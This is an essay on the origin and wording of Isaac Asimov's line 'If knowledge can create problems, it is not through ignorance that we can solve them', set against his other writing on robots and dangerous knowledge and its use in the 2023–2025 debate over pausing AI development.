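# Asimov's "If knowledge can create problems" and its use in the debate over pausing AI

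## Where the sentence comes from and how its wording changed

A saying attributed to Isaac Asimov reads, "If knowledge can create problems, it is not through ignorance that we can solve ..." Opponents of a pause in AI development, meaning a temporary halt to training AI systems above some level of capability, quote it as a reason to continue. Asimov wrote almost exactly these words, but he was writing about another subject, and the first word is different in the printed book.

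Asimov (1920–1992) was a Russian-born American biochemist who gave up university teaching to write full time. He became a major popular science writer and was also a novelist, best known for the *Foundation* stories and *I, Robot*.

The sentence comes from Asimov's survey of science for general readers, published by Basic Books of New York in 1960 as *The Intelligent Man's Guide to Science*. Revised editions followed in 1965 (*The New Intelligent Man's Guide to Science*), 1972 (*Asimov's Guide to Science*) and 1984 (*Asimov's New Guide to Science*). The third title replaced "man" with Asimov's name, as Kirkus Reviews noted in its review *Asimov's New Guide to Science* (1984). In the fourth edition, the sentence appears on page 15, at the end of the opening chapter, and begins with "while". *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Ignorance*, part of Today in Science History's online dictionary of science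 quotations, gives both that wording and the page number.

### The end of the first chapter

The journal *Hyphen* later reprinted the chapter, "What Is Science?", from a 1985 printing of the book. Asimov starts with curiosity, which he traces back to the first organisms that had to look for food. He retells the stories of Eve and of Pandora, who opened a forbidden box and let out disease and famine. He admits that people can misuse curiosity, but still calls it "one of the noblest properties of the human mind". He then gives a short history of method, from Greek geometry through Galileo's experiments to Newton.

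In Asimov's telling, scientists came to share their results freely only late in that history, and science did not win out completely until they did. His example is Niccolò Tartaglia, a sixteenth-century mathematician who tried to keep his method for solving cubic equations secret. Geronimo Cardano got it out of him with a promise of confidentiality and then published it. Asimov thinks Cardano behaved badly but was right that such a discovery had to be made public. This view that discoveries should be published is the closest the chapter comes to a rule about what scientists should do with them.

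Asimov begins the closing pages, headed "Modern Science", by saying that science and human beings have not lived happily ever after. Any educated man could follow science while it was mostly deduction, he writes, though women rarely got the education. Observation and experiment took far more work, and amateurs dropped out. An unusually gifted man could still master every field in the century after Newton, but by 1800 nobody could, and each generation of scientists has specialised more narrowly than the last.

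Specialists can no longer read each other's papers, and this harms science because basic advances often come when one speciality draws on another. Asimov finds it "even more ominous" that scientists have lost touch with everybody else. The public comes to see them as magicians, "feared rather than admired", and many young people turn away from science because it seems open only to a peculiar few.

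He then turns to open hostility, which he says has existed among the young since the Second World War, "even among the educated young in the colleges". He thinks the reason is that industrial society, which rests on two centuries of scientific discovery, now suffers from the side effects of that success. Better medicine has set off runaway population growth, chemical plants and combustion engines foul the water and air, and the demand for materials and energy is using up the earth's crust. He complains that it is all too easy to blame this on "science" and "scientists" (the quotation marks are his). The paragraph ends with his statement that people who do so "do not quite understand that while knowledge can create problems ...".

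In the paragraph after he mentions pollution, Asimov returns to the gap between scientists and the public and how to close it. He says scientists should explain their work as simply and to as many people as possible, and nonscientists should listen. Listening takes no special talent, he argues, just as one can enjoy Shakespeare or a Beethoven symphony without being able to write either. His first reason for this effort is that nobody can feel at home in the modern world, or judge its problems and "the possible solutions to those problems", without some intelligent notion of what scientists are doing.

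That answer makes it fairly clear that by "ignorance" Asimov means the ignorance of people who do not follow science, including the college students who blame it for dirty air. In the passage, he defends science against blame and pleads for public understanding. He does not discuss halting any research or mention AI, although robots and home computers were among the new subjects of the 1984 edition.

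The clause is worded generally, and judging by his other remarks on dangerous knowledge, Asimov probably would have stood by the general claim. But he gives no argument for it here. He lists problems that had already arrived, and he does not say what knowledge would solve them.

### The wordings in circulation

The popular wording is usually quoted without a source. David Gurteen, who runs an online community for people interested in knowledge management and has collected over 800 quotations, prints it in *On problems, knowledge and ignorance by Isaac Asimov* with Asimov's name but no book, page or year. Quotewise, a quotation site, also gives it without a source. Today in Science History is more careful with the 1984 sentence, but its page on Asimov and ignorance has another version, about science instead of knowledge, with only a row of dots where the source should be.

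| Version | Opening | Source given | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1984 sentence | "while knowledge can create problems" | *Asimov's New Guide to Science*, page 15 | "it is not through ignorance that we can solve them" |
| The popular wording | "If knowledge can create problems" | None | The same as in 1984 |
| The version about science | "Though science can cause problems" | None | "it is not by ignorance that we will solve them" |

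Replacing "while" with "if" changes the meaning little. "While" concedes that knowledge sometimes creates problems. "If" can concede this too, but it also lets a reader treat the problems as hypothetical, which Asimov, who had just listed three, did not intend. The version about science changes more, because it narrows the subject and its "will" sounds like a prediction, whereas Asimov was commenting on the means of solving problems. Somebody may have been paraphrasing from memory.

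Cutting the clause out of its sentence distorts its meaning more than changing the conjunction does. In the book, the clause states what certain people fail to understand, and the reader knows who they are, what they are angry about and whom they blame for it. Without that context, "problems" can mean any harm from any discovery, including one that nobody has made yet, and "ignorance" can mean any decision not to find something out, or to put off finding it out. Asimov was criticizing people who blamed scientists for pollution. As a maxim, the clause can be used just as well to criticize people who want scientists to wait, and a reader who sees only the maxim cannot tell which group he meant.

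### Where the "if" might have come from

Asimov himself may have written "if" in an earlier edition, or the sentence may have changed slightly when it was translated into another language and back into English. The evidence on both possibilities is indirect.

Parts of the chapter are certainly old. Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Knowledge* traces the remark about mastering every field in the century after Newton to page 19 of the 1960 edition, so at least the start of the argument about specialisation was there from the beginning. The table of contents in CSUCA's catalogue entry for *Asimov's Guide to science* confirms that "What is science?" was again the first chapter in 1972. Neither fact shows whether those editions contained the paragraph on hostility.

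The book's text changed between editions. Leon Svirsky, the editor at Basic Books, cut the 1960 manuscript by about a quarter without Asimov's permission, according to Asimov Reviews' *The Intelligent Man's Guide to Science*, written by a reader who owns all four editions. Asimov hated the result. He restored most of the cut material in the 1965 edition, according to Asimov Reviews' *The New Intelligent Man's Guide to Science*, and the publisher advertised about 70,000 new words in addition. A sentence missing from the first edition could have first appeared in any of the three revisions.

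The best clue is Lorenzo Cortina's Spanish translation, *Introducción a la ciencia I* (2012), which circulates as an e-book. It begins the sentence with "si" ("if"): "Si el conocimiento crea problemas, es evidente que no podremos resolverlos mediante la ignorancia" (roughly, "if knowledge creates problems, we plainly won't be able to solve them through ignorance"). The sentence mentions the people who blame science only in a later clause, so it already reads somewhat like a maxim.

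The e-book lists the 1984 edition as its original, but much of its first chapter seems to follow an older English text. It dates the hostility of the young to 1960–1970, while the 1984 edition dates it to the whole period since the Second World War. It says a human being takes in more than a hundred million items of information in a lifetime; the 1984 edition says up to 15 trillion. It says heavy objects sink and light ones float, while the 1984 edition correctly refers to density. It also lacks the 1984 edition's aside about women's education. A translator working from the 1984 text is unlikely to have introduced all of these changes.

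According to the Spanish preface, the 1972 edition came out in Spanish in 1973. The publisher probably kept much of that translation and had Cortina add the new material. A paragraph that looks back on 1960–1970 cannot come from the 1960 edition and is unlikely to come from the 1965 one, which leaves 1972. The 1984 English text also seems to have been edited at this point. Asimov writes that "since the Second World War" such feelings "were to be found" among the young, where one would expect "have been". This mismatch would arise if a writer replaced an opening like "in the 1960s" without changing the verb.

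So the 1972 edition probably included the thought in some form, and its sentence may have begun with "if". The Spanish sentence begins with "si", which is the obvious translation of "if" but an odd one for "while", which a translator would more naturally render as "aunque" or "si bien". But the translator was free with the rest of the sentence and may have been free with the first word too. Checking the end of chapter 1 in the 1972 edition would mostly settle the question.

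It is much less likely that the popular wording came from translating the sentence into Spanish and back. It matches the 1984 sentence in fourteen of its fifteen words, all but the first, and nobody translating the printed Spanish back into English would have arrived at those fourteen by chance. The Spanish saying that people share online also differs from the printed one. Quotewise gives it as "Si el conocimiento puede crear problemas", followed by "no es con la ignorancia con lo que podremos resolverlo". This follows the English saying phrase by phrase, including the "can", but gets the last pronoun wrong (a singular "it" for the plural "problems"). The entry opens with "Gustavo Solivellas dice" ("Gustavo Solivellas says"), so somebody apparently copied it from a person of that name who was passing it on. The saying looks like a translation from an English version that already began with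 "if".

The origin of the "if" is still unknown, and the available dates do not help much. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* lists a 1993 Barcelona printing of Cortina's translation, so Spanish readers probably had the "si" in print by then. The quotation pages give no date for the popular wording in either language. Someone may also have blended the 1984 sentence with another line attributed to Asimov on Quotewise, which contains the words "if knowledge presented danger", but there is no evidence that this happened.

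The attribution to Asimov is correct. He published the sentence in 1984, in reply to people who blamed scientists for overpopulation and pollution. People usually quote it with one conjunction changed and without that context.

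## What else Asimov wrote about dangerous knowledge

Asimov did not argue for the 1984 sentence in the book where it appears. He came closer to doing so elsewhere, mostly when he wrote or spoke about robots. Some of that material dates from 1983, when he was revising the book.

### Wisdom as the answer

The fullest statement is in "The Story Behind the Robot Novels", an introduction to later printings of Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a detective novel about a policeman with a robot partner. The introduction has a 1983 copyright date and mentions that Doubleday published *The Robots of Dawn* in October of that year. Author Wars' *The Story Behind the Robot Novels*, an online bibliography entry, also gives 1983 and lists paperbacks of *The Caves of Steel* and its sequel that include the introduction. The introduction probably first appeared in one of these, late in 1983 or soon after.

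In it, Asimov recalls the robot stories he read when he was young. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, artificial workers rebel and wipe out the human species. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* had already shown an artificial human bringing disaster on a smaller scale. Other writers copied the pattern through the 1920s and 1930s, and the moral was always that there are things people were not meant to know. Asimov could not believe "that if knowledge presented danger, the solution was ignorance". He thought the solution "had to be wisdom", by which he meant learning to handle a danger safely instead of refusing to look at it. He adds that fire was dangerous from the start, speech even more so, and that both still are, but people would not be human without them.

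This must be the source of the Quotewise line containing "if knowledge presented danger". Asimov makes almost the same point here as in the 1984 sentence, but he also names a solution. The popular wording includes only his rejection of ignorance.

The examples favour his side, since nobody ever had the choice of refusing speech. Asimov gave a longer list in the introduction to *Robot Visions*, a 1990 collection of stories and essays (Publishers Weekly, *Robot Visions*, 1990). In the Spanish translation, *Visiones De Robot*, he says that language brought both communication and lies, and that the compass improved navigation but led to the destruction of civilizations in Mexico and Peru. He adds that cars are very useful but kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that medicine has saved millions of lives but made the population explosion worse. He writes that one could conclude each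 time that people were not meant to know such things, but surely nobody can expect us to give up all knowledge and return to the state of *Australopithecus*, an apelike early relative of humans.

That is a good reply to someone who wants to give up all knowledge, but hardly anyone does. A reader could agree with the whole list and still think people should leave a particular thing undiscovered, or discover it later.

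Asimov was in his sixties when he described what he had believed as a youngster, but there is some earlier evidence that he wasn't reading a later opinion back into his youth. A University of Michigan web page quotes his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, a collection that Blaha dates to 1964 in *The Robot Stories* (2019). In the introduction, Asimov says he quickly tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, and that he resented "the purely faustian interpretation of science", after Faust, who sold his soul for knowledge. The quoted passage doesn't mention wisdom, but it shows the same dislike of the old moral.

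### Robots with safeguards

Asimov answered that moral with his robot stories. He thought of robots as "engineering devices with built-in safeguards", as he put it in 1983. On December 23, 1940, he and John Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, began to put the safeguards into words. These became the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov first used explicitly in the story "Runaround" in March 1942. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless an order conflicts with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

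Asimov didn't think his Three Laws of Robotics were very original. In 1983 he gave two lectures in a series sponsored by NASA and the College of William and Mary, and NASA printed edited transcripts in Burke, Bergman and Asimov's *The Impact of Science on Society* (1985). He told the audience that the laws apply to every tool, because a tool should be safe to use, do its job, and survive to be used again. As an example of safety, he said that swords have hilts so that your hand doesn't slide along the blade when you stab somebody.

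In the stories, the manufacturer builds the laws into the robot's brain, so the knowledge of how to make a robot comes with the knowledge of how to make it safe. Asimov trusted this arrangement, at least for robots. Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* quotes him as saying he had convinced himself that the laws were "both necessary and sufficient for human safety".

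His plots give less reason for confidence. In "Runaround," operators on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. Because the robot was expensive, its makers had strengthened the third law, which requires it to protect itself, and it ends up circling the selenium pool, caught between that law and the order. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) retells the story and argues that many of his other stories also show how hard it is to apply the laws without disaster, partly because "harm" has no universal definition. Asimov later added a law that put humanity as a whole above any individual, which allowed robots to excuse local atrocities as serving the greater good.

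Asimov admitted in the introduction to *Robot Visions* that safeguards could be faulty or inadequate, or fail under unexpected stress. But he thought such failures would always give the makers experience they could use to improve the next model. Engineers have made cars and aeroplanes safer this way. That method works only if a failure leaves enough people alive and in control to build the next model, and Asimov seems to have assumed that robot failures would.

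He also assumed that the makers could permanently write a rule into the machine. According to Nautilus, developers of most commercial chatbots train a model on a huge amount of text and then adjust it with human or AI feedback, sometimes guided by a loose list of principles and a few hard rules. That is a much weaker safeguard than the Three Laws. Someone who cites Asimov's robots as proof that dangerous machines can be made safe is relying on a solution he invented for the plot.

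The "wisdom" passage has already appeared in the debate about AI, in support of regulation. *Learning from Isaac Asimov* (2023), an editorial in the magazine Moment, quotes it with small errors and without naming the introduction it comes from. The editor credits Asimov with getting people to think about how to govern AI and says "we need to do the same". The editor also doubts that companies will follow any rules except their own, and asks whether any one government could seriously regulate or stop the development of AI.

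### The Frankenstein complex and the NASA lectures

Asimov called the fear that robots will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". He used the name both for the plots he disliked and for the distrust of robots that he expected from the public. He thought people might know about the Three Laws and still feel an "ineradicable fear and distrust", a phrase that Giant Freakin Robot quotes.

In his first NASA lecture, on computers, Asimov took some of the fears seriously. He said robots would put people out of work and were sometimes "very literally dangerous". He described the death of a young mechanic at a Japanese factory, where a robot stood behind a chain-link fence and opening the gate cut off its power. The mechanic jumped over the fence to save a second or two, switched the robot off by hand, and apparently switched it on again with his elbow. Asimov considered the gate a version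 of the First Law, fitted outside the robot because industrial robots were too simple to have it inside.

Asimov was hopeful about jobs, but with a large reservation. He said new technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, but the new ones would demand more skill, and people who had spent their lives on repetitive work might be hard to retrain. He thought society would have to be "extremely wise and extremely humane" to prevent needless suffering in the meantime, and he wasn't sure it was.

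Asimov was less worried that computers would surpass people. He thought they would have a different kind of intelligence, good at calculation, while people kept insight and creativity. He thought it might be impossible to build a computer with humanlike intelligence, and wasteful to try in any case. He asked why anyone would go to enormous trouble to build a computer that can write a story when there are plenty of unemployed writers. Companies have since built such computers, so this part of his argument is no longer very reassuring.

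An audience member then asked how far society would want computer technology to develop. This is the closest the lecture comes to discussing a pause. Asimov answered that in his stories, societies with the Frankenstein complex "call a halt to computer development" and allow robots only in outer space, because people fear for their jobs, dread the transition and don't trust the robots to be harmless. He thought something like this could happen, even though a computerized society might look beautiful to a "cockeyed optimist" like himself. But he thought it might be too late, because industry, the army and the tax office already depended on computers, and it would be "difficult to stop it at any particular level".

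Opponents of a pause can fairly use this answer as evidence of his sympathies, because calling a fear a "complex" implies that it isn't well founded. But his remark about the difficulty of stopping is a forecast, and he didn't say that a halt would be wrong if the machines were unsafe. In the stories he was describing, the machines are mostly safe and the public is mistaken about them.

The next questioner asked whether he still expected disaster, as he had some twenty years earlier. He said he did, because nuclear war could destroy civilization at once, and overpopulation, pollution and the misuse of resources could destroy it more slowly. "Naturally, in a talk like this," he said, "I pretend that we will be wise enough". So the lecture's optimism was, by his own account, partly a performance, and people who quote him as a cheerful believer in progress should consider that.

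His second lecture, on space, contains the argument missing from the 1984 book, because it says what sort of knowledge would solve the problems and why going back wouldn't. People who blame industry for pollution can only recommend giving it up, he said, and with 4.5 billion people to support, "we have the tiger by the tail". He proposed moving factories into orbit and collecting solar power there. The argument against going back depends on people already relying on the technology they would have to give up, so it works much better for industry in 1983 than for a machine that nobody has built yet. He was also willing to restrict where scientists did dangerous experiments, and in the same lecture he proposed carrying them out in orbit, where most of the risk would fall only on informed volunteers.

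### Science ahead of wisdom

Two short remarks by Asimov in *Isaac Asimov's Book of Science and Nature Quotations* (1988) support different conclusions. In one, which Today in Science History traces to page 176, he notes that nobody knew nuclear energy existed until 1901. He says that wishing ourselves back in "the ignorance of 1900" is understandable but useless.

The wish is useless because people can't unlearn what they know. This supports the popular wording as a reply to anyone who hopes to undo an existing discovery, such as the basic methods for training AI systems. But it doesn't settle whether the physicists of 1900 should have gone ahead if they had known what was coming. By calling the wish understandable, Asimov also admits that the knowledge had terrible consequences.

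In the other remark, he says the saddest aspect of life at the time is that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Science* cites page 281 of the 1988 book for it. The page number is useful because the site marks several other sayings attributed to him as unverified.

This remark is about pace, and supporters of a pause can quote it as fairly as their opponents quote the 1984 sentence. It is especially awkward for the opponents alongside the 1983 introduction. If wisdom is the solution to dangerous knowledge, and knowledge is growing faster than wisdom, then the dangers are growing faster than the solution. One could respond by slowing science down or by helping society become wise sooner, and nearly all of Asimov's own suggestions were of the second kind.

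He never quite defined wisdom, but he hinted at where it should come from. In *The Roving Mind* (1983), as Today in Science History quotes it, he wrote that specialists miss things outside their speciality and need the judgment of nonspecialists, so science has become "too important to be left to the scientists". In the *Los Angeles Times* in March 1989, he asked whether scientifically illiterate Americans could choose the right leaders to deal with worldwide dangers. He wanted the public to learn some science and then have a say in what happens with it.

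Asimov also didn't think that science would produce solutions automatically. In an essay in *Asimov on Science Fiction* (1981), he wrote that problems and catastrophes may be inevitable but solutions are not. He had written earlier, in *Today and Tomorrow* (1974), that every danger facing the world could be traced back to science, and that anything that saved the world would also be traced back to science. That is probably the best line in his work for an opponent of a pause, because it implies that stopping science would also stop whatever might save the world. Both lines are on the same page of Today in Science History.

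In a more extreme remark attributed to Asimov, the speaker says that even if people are wise enough to gain knowledge but not wise enough to control it, and so destroy themselves, knowledge would still be better than ignorance. The speaker calls this "the choice of Achilles", after the Greek hero who preferred a short and glorious life to a long and obscure one. If Asimov wrote it, he was prepared to accept the end of humanity for the sake of knowledge. But Today in Science History has found the remark only on the web, always without a citation, and regards the attribution as uncertain. No printed source has turned up, so it can't serve as evidence of what he thought.

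The texts with known dates are enough to show that Asimov opposed renouncing knowledge, so opponents of a pause quote him correctly when they cite him for that. He also wanted safeguards in the machines and wisdom in the people who use them, and he worried that the wisdom was coming too slowly. He never discusses in these texts a temporary halt to give wisdom time to catch up.

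## The argument against a pause that the line is used to make

### Who has used the line about AI

Asimov never discussed a temporary halt, so anyone who quotes him against one has to supply the connection to AI. Public examples of this are surprisingly hard to find. The popular wording appears on many quotation sites, but no leading figure in the AI debate seems to have used it against a pause. There may well be examples in talks or forum threads, since a short, unsourced saying is easy to miss. If opponents of a pause do quote it, it is probably mostly in informal arguments.

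The closest documented use is an anonymous commentary on a quotation site, *If knowledge can create problems, it is not through ignorance*. Its writer lists the ethics of AI and genetic engineering among the dilemmas science has created, and recommends "developing more knowledge" rather than avoiding it. The passage doesn't mention a pause or any other proposal. The writer also worries about people who reject scientific consensus, but someone can accept every established finding about AI and still want companies to wait before training a larger model.

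Gurteen and Quotewise print the line without applying it to AI, and no Spanish or French example has turned up either.

The European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga* (2023) (Irish for "The Artificial Intelligence Act") contains the transcript of its June 13, 2023 debate on the EU's AI Act. None of the first seven speakers used Asimov's line, though two members of the European Commission came close to its idea. Thierry Breton said that the law was meant to set a clear framework, not to take a pause. Margrethe Vestager said that "only by embracing something can you control it". Both were defending a law that restricts AI, so people can dislike a pause and still want AI restricted.

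Another writer cited Galileo to make the argument. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes AI as dangerous to humanity, but its author wants people to "discover how to avoid the dangers" instead of giving AI up. The author admits that this resembles Adam and Eve eating the apple, but sides with Galileo, who didn't believe that the God who gave people reason intended them not to use it.

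### LeCun and Ng on the 2023 letter

Two well-known AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, made a fuller version of the argument in public, without mentioning Asimov. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. The two spoke on April 7, 2023, at an event held by DeepLearning.AI, an education company Ng had founded (Thierer 2023, *On Pausing AI*). They were answering an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

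LeCun said the call for a delay looked to him like "a new wave of obscurantism", and asked why anyone would slow the progress of knowledge and science. He favoured regulating products that reach the public, but his objection to regulating research and development was very close to Asimov's thought. He thought such regulation would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make the technology better and safer.

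"Obscurantism" is a harsh word for the letter's supporters, because it means opposing knowledge itself. Hardly anyone does that, and Bostrom (2011) remarks in *Information Hazards* that few people even call themselves obscurantists. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and an old friend of LeCun's, signed the letter. LeCun attributed their disagreement to politics, saying that Bengio distrusted companies that control a technology for profit. He added that they both wanted AI research to be open.

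LeCun's later remarks in the conversation weaken his defence of research. He said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research and development, and complained that the company no longer revealed how its products worked. If that is right, the pause proposed in the letter would mainly have delayed products, which LeCun was willing to regulate, and one company was keeping the knowledge at stake to itself. Asimov thought Cardano was right to publish Tartaglia's secret method, so he too would have disliked that secrecy.

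LeCun also doubted that larger versions of the same models would lead to human-level intelligence. He expected new designs to make AI systems much more controllable. But a pause on training larger models of the GPT-4 type would still let researchers look for those designs, at least until they wanted to train one above the pause's limit.

His historical example was the printing press. He said the Catholic Church feared it would destroy society, and in a sense it did, by leading to the Protestant movement and religious wars, but it also spread science and the Enlightenment. The Ottoman Empire, he said, stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater. Like Asimov's compass and motor car, the press is an example of a technology with large harms and larger benefits. The Ottoman case shows what a society can lose by shutting out a technology for a very long time, which is a much bigger step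 than waiting six months.

Ng put more weight on what people would lose during a pause. He said AI was already creating a lot of value in areas like education and healthcare, and that a model better than GPT-4 would help all of these uses. He didn't think competing labs would slow down voluntarily, and he thought a law forcing them to would be "terrible innovation policy". He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public money for basic research. He said companies should release systems in a limited way first and watch for harm.

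Ng accepted one precedent for restricting research. The letter's supporters often compared AI with recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on containment measures for some of those experiments. Ng thought the measures were a good idea because a new disease could escape from a laboratory and even the most powerful governments couldn't stop it. But he thought governments could make AI companies shut down their servers, and that an AI system outsmarting billions of people was implausible for decades or longer.

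So Ng agreed that limiting research can be right when an experiment might release something that people can't take back. He disagreed with the letter's supporters about whether AI could become such a thing, and neither Asimov's line nor the charge of obscurantism helps answer that question. LeCun was stricter about what would justify a pause. When an audience member asked him, he answered that if a small trial revealed real harm, the company should stop that product, but nobody should ban all AI research.

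Both men were relying on long timelines. LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually match or surpass people in every domain, but he thought this was decades away and compared planning for it to designing seatbelts before anyone had a car. Ng expected another 30 or 50 years of progress, so a six-month pause seemed pointless to him. AI has advanced much faster than either of them expected, so the claim that it is too early to work on the dangers is now the weakest part of their case. The claim that researchers learn about safety by building systems doesn't depend on the timelines.

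### Bailey on trial and error

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, developed that last claim in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). He objects to the letter's demand that labs develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. He thinks meeting that demand would take nearly perfect foresight, and that people are terrible at predicting the future, especially apocalypses. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. A few years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

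These examples are weaker than they look. Russell gave humanity a one in four chance of survival, so its survival is only modest evidence that he was wrong. No list of past forecasts could include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Ehrlich's forecast supports both Bailey and Asimov's line better, because new crop varieties helped to prevent the famines. Asimov himself could almost be counted among the doomsayers, given what he told his NASA audience.

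Bailey's positive argument is that people gain new knowledge and technology through trial and error. He cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in February 2023 that ideas that look right in theory often play out "more strangely than expected" in practice. Altman wanted to deploy weaker versions of the technology and learn from them, so that developers would face fewer situations where they had only one chance to get it right. Bailey also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that future AI systems may fail in new ways, and that it makes little sense to design controls before anyone knows much about those failures.

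An earlier Reason article, *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'*, makes much the same case and adds that China would be unlikely to join a moratorium. This objection is serious, but it is about who would build powerful AI first, and it would hold even if nobody expected to learn anything about safety from building it.

Bailey's faith in trial and error is much like Asimov's, and it also depends on people surviving each failure. Altman's statement implies that they might not survive every failure with AI, because a developer who tries to reduce the number of situations with only one chance to get it right must think that some could occur. Knowing which steps are small also takes some foresight, although Bailey treats the strategy of small steps as an alternative to foresight.

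### The argument in steps

With these pieces, an opponent of a pause can build a complete argument around Asimov's line:

1. AI creates problems.
2. Solving those problems takes knowledge.
3. AI research produces that knowledge.
4. A pause stops the research.
5. So a pause prevents people from solving the problems.

Asimov admits in the line that knowledge can create problems, and claims only that solving them takes knowledge. The argument against a pause also depends on AI research producing the right knowledge and on a pause stopping that research. LeCun, Ng and Bailey had to argue for those claims separately.

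Asimov's claim that ignorance doesn't solve problems is fairly safe. LeCun listed making AI systems controllable and factual among the problems still to solve, and nobody is going to solve either one by knowing less. The claim does have exceptions if it is read as a universal law. Bostrom lists cases in which people deliberately maintain ignorance, for example to keep juries impartial or to protect national security. Researchers measuring the placebo effect also don't tell patients which treatment they have received. But the patients' ignorance helps the researchers learn something, so that example hardly counts against Asimov.

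Bostrom writes mainly about information hazards, which he defines as risks that the spread, or possible spread, of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He says he isn't weighing these harms against the benefits of information. His paper therefore shows that more knowledge can make some problems worse, but not that it usually does or that this applies to AI research in general.

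The argument also needs claims that the line doesn't supply, and these are much less certain, partly because "research" covers both capability work, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which is meant to understand them, predict their behavior and keep them under control. The knowledge needed to solve AI's problems comes mostly from safety research, while a halt to training above some level of capability mainly restricts capability work. An opponent of a pause therefore has to show that it would hinder safety research too.

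### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The best support for this argument is the claim that some failures appear only in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. If that is true, researchers can't study such a failure until somebody has trained a model that has it. They could study existing models during a pause, but the pause would only delay their first encounter with the new failures.

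There is decent evidence that developers discover what a model can do by training and testing it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the 2023 letter during a year at OpenAI. His reply, *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, notes that GPT-4 could correctly manipulate images although nobody had programmed it to do anything like that. Bailey recounts that researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also had to test GPT-4 before they could report that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. If abilities can surprise people like this, dangerous behaviour probably can too, and a theory worked out on weaker models might miss it.

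Aaronson concluded from the same facts that the case for treating AI with extreme caution was far from absurd, and he didn't rule out that advanced AI might one day need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. Surprising abilities are a reason to study a new model closely, but also a reason to be nervous about training it. Not all safety research needs the newest model. Aaronson, for example, described his own work at OpenAI as being on the theoretical foundations of safety.

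LeCun gave an example of capability work that had improved safety. He said that an earlier type of large language model than GPT-4 had let social networks detect hate speech in most of the world's languages, which had been impossible four or five years before. He gave no figures, and he worked for a company that runs such networks. But the example is reasonable, because better language models are better at reading. More capable AI could also help with harder safety problems, such as checking the work of other AI systems.

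Ng's example was that ChatGPT and similar models were much less toxic than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before them. He called this "real progress", though the models still made things up. The example supports his view that safety was improving, but it doesn't show that safety research needs ever more capable models. The improvement came from instruction tuning, in which developers further train an existing model to follow instructions, and much of that work could continue during a pause.

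The argument is therefore strongest for failures that researchers can't reproduce in any existing model, and that do little enough damage when they first appear that people can study and fix them. Researchers can start studying failures that existing models already show without a larger model. If the first serious failure might be irreversible, Ng's own reasoning about escaped pathogens would support holding back.

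## The reply that the line says nothing about pace

Someone who wants a pause can accept the 1984 sentence and argue that, because AI's problems take knowledge to solve, capability work should wait until researchers have more of it. Asimov wrote about what solves problems, not about how fast anyone should build more capable systems or whether the knowledge should come before or after them.

This is plainly right as a reading of Asimov's sentence, but it only supports a pause that leaves people free to learn. If a proposal also stopped the research that would make AI safer, its opponents could fairly object that it would keep people ignorant. So it matters what each proposal would stop, and three prominent ones differ a lot.

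### What the proposals would stop

In 2023, LeCun and Ng were answering an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked for the six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 and wanted governments to impose one if the labs wouldn't agree. They said they weren't asking for a pause on AI development in general. Labs and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety rules, and researchers would work on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The signatories also wanted public money for safety research. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause.

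It is hard to call the proposed pause a plan for ignorance. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and could be defined by a limit on the computation used in training. Everyone else could continue their work, and the labs could keep studying GPT-4. Researchers would have lost six months with models better than GPT-4, which matters to the extent that safety research needs frontier models.

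The six-month figure is a little misleading, though. Bailey objected to the condition that labs first be confident of good effects, which has no time limit, and the institute admitted that the rules it wanted would take longer than six months. A lab that took both seriously might have had to wait for years. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but no leading lab announced a pause in response.

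The institute's next appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, had no time limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its October 22, 2025 release. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement doesn't propose restricting AI below that level.

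The signatories disagree about whether they asked for a halt to research. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described the Statement as "calling for superintelligence research to stop". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had helped with the 2023 letter, said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio wanted more research, saying people must "scientifically determine" how to design AI systems that can't harm anyone.

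Bengio's reading fits the text better. The Statement is about "development", and scientists can't reach a consensus on safe superintelligence without studying the question. If the signatory in Asia Times were right, the Statement would forbid the research needed to lift its own prohibition, and Asimov's line would be a very good answer to it.

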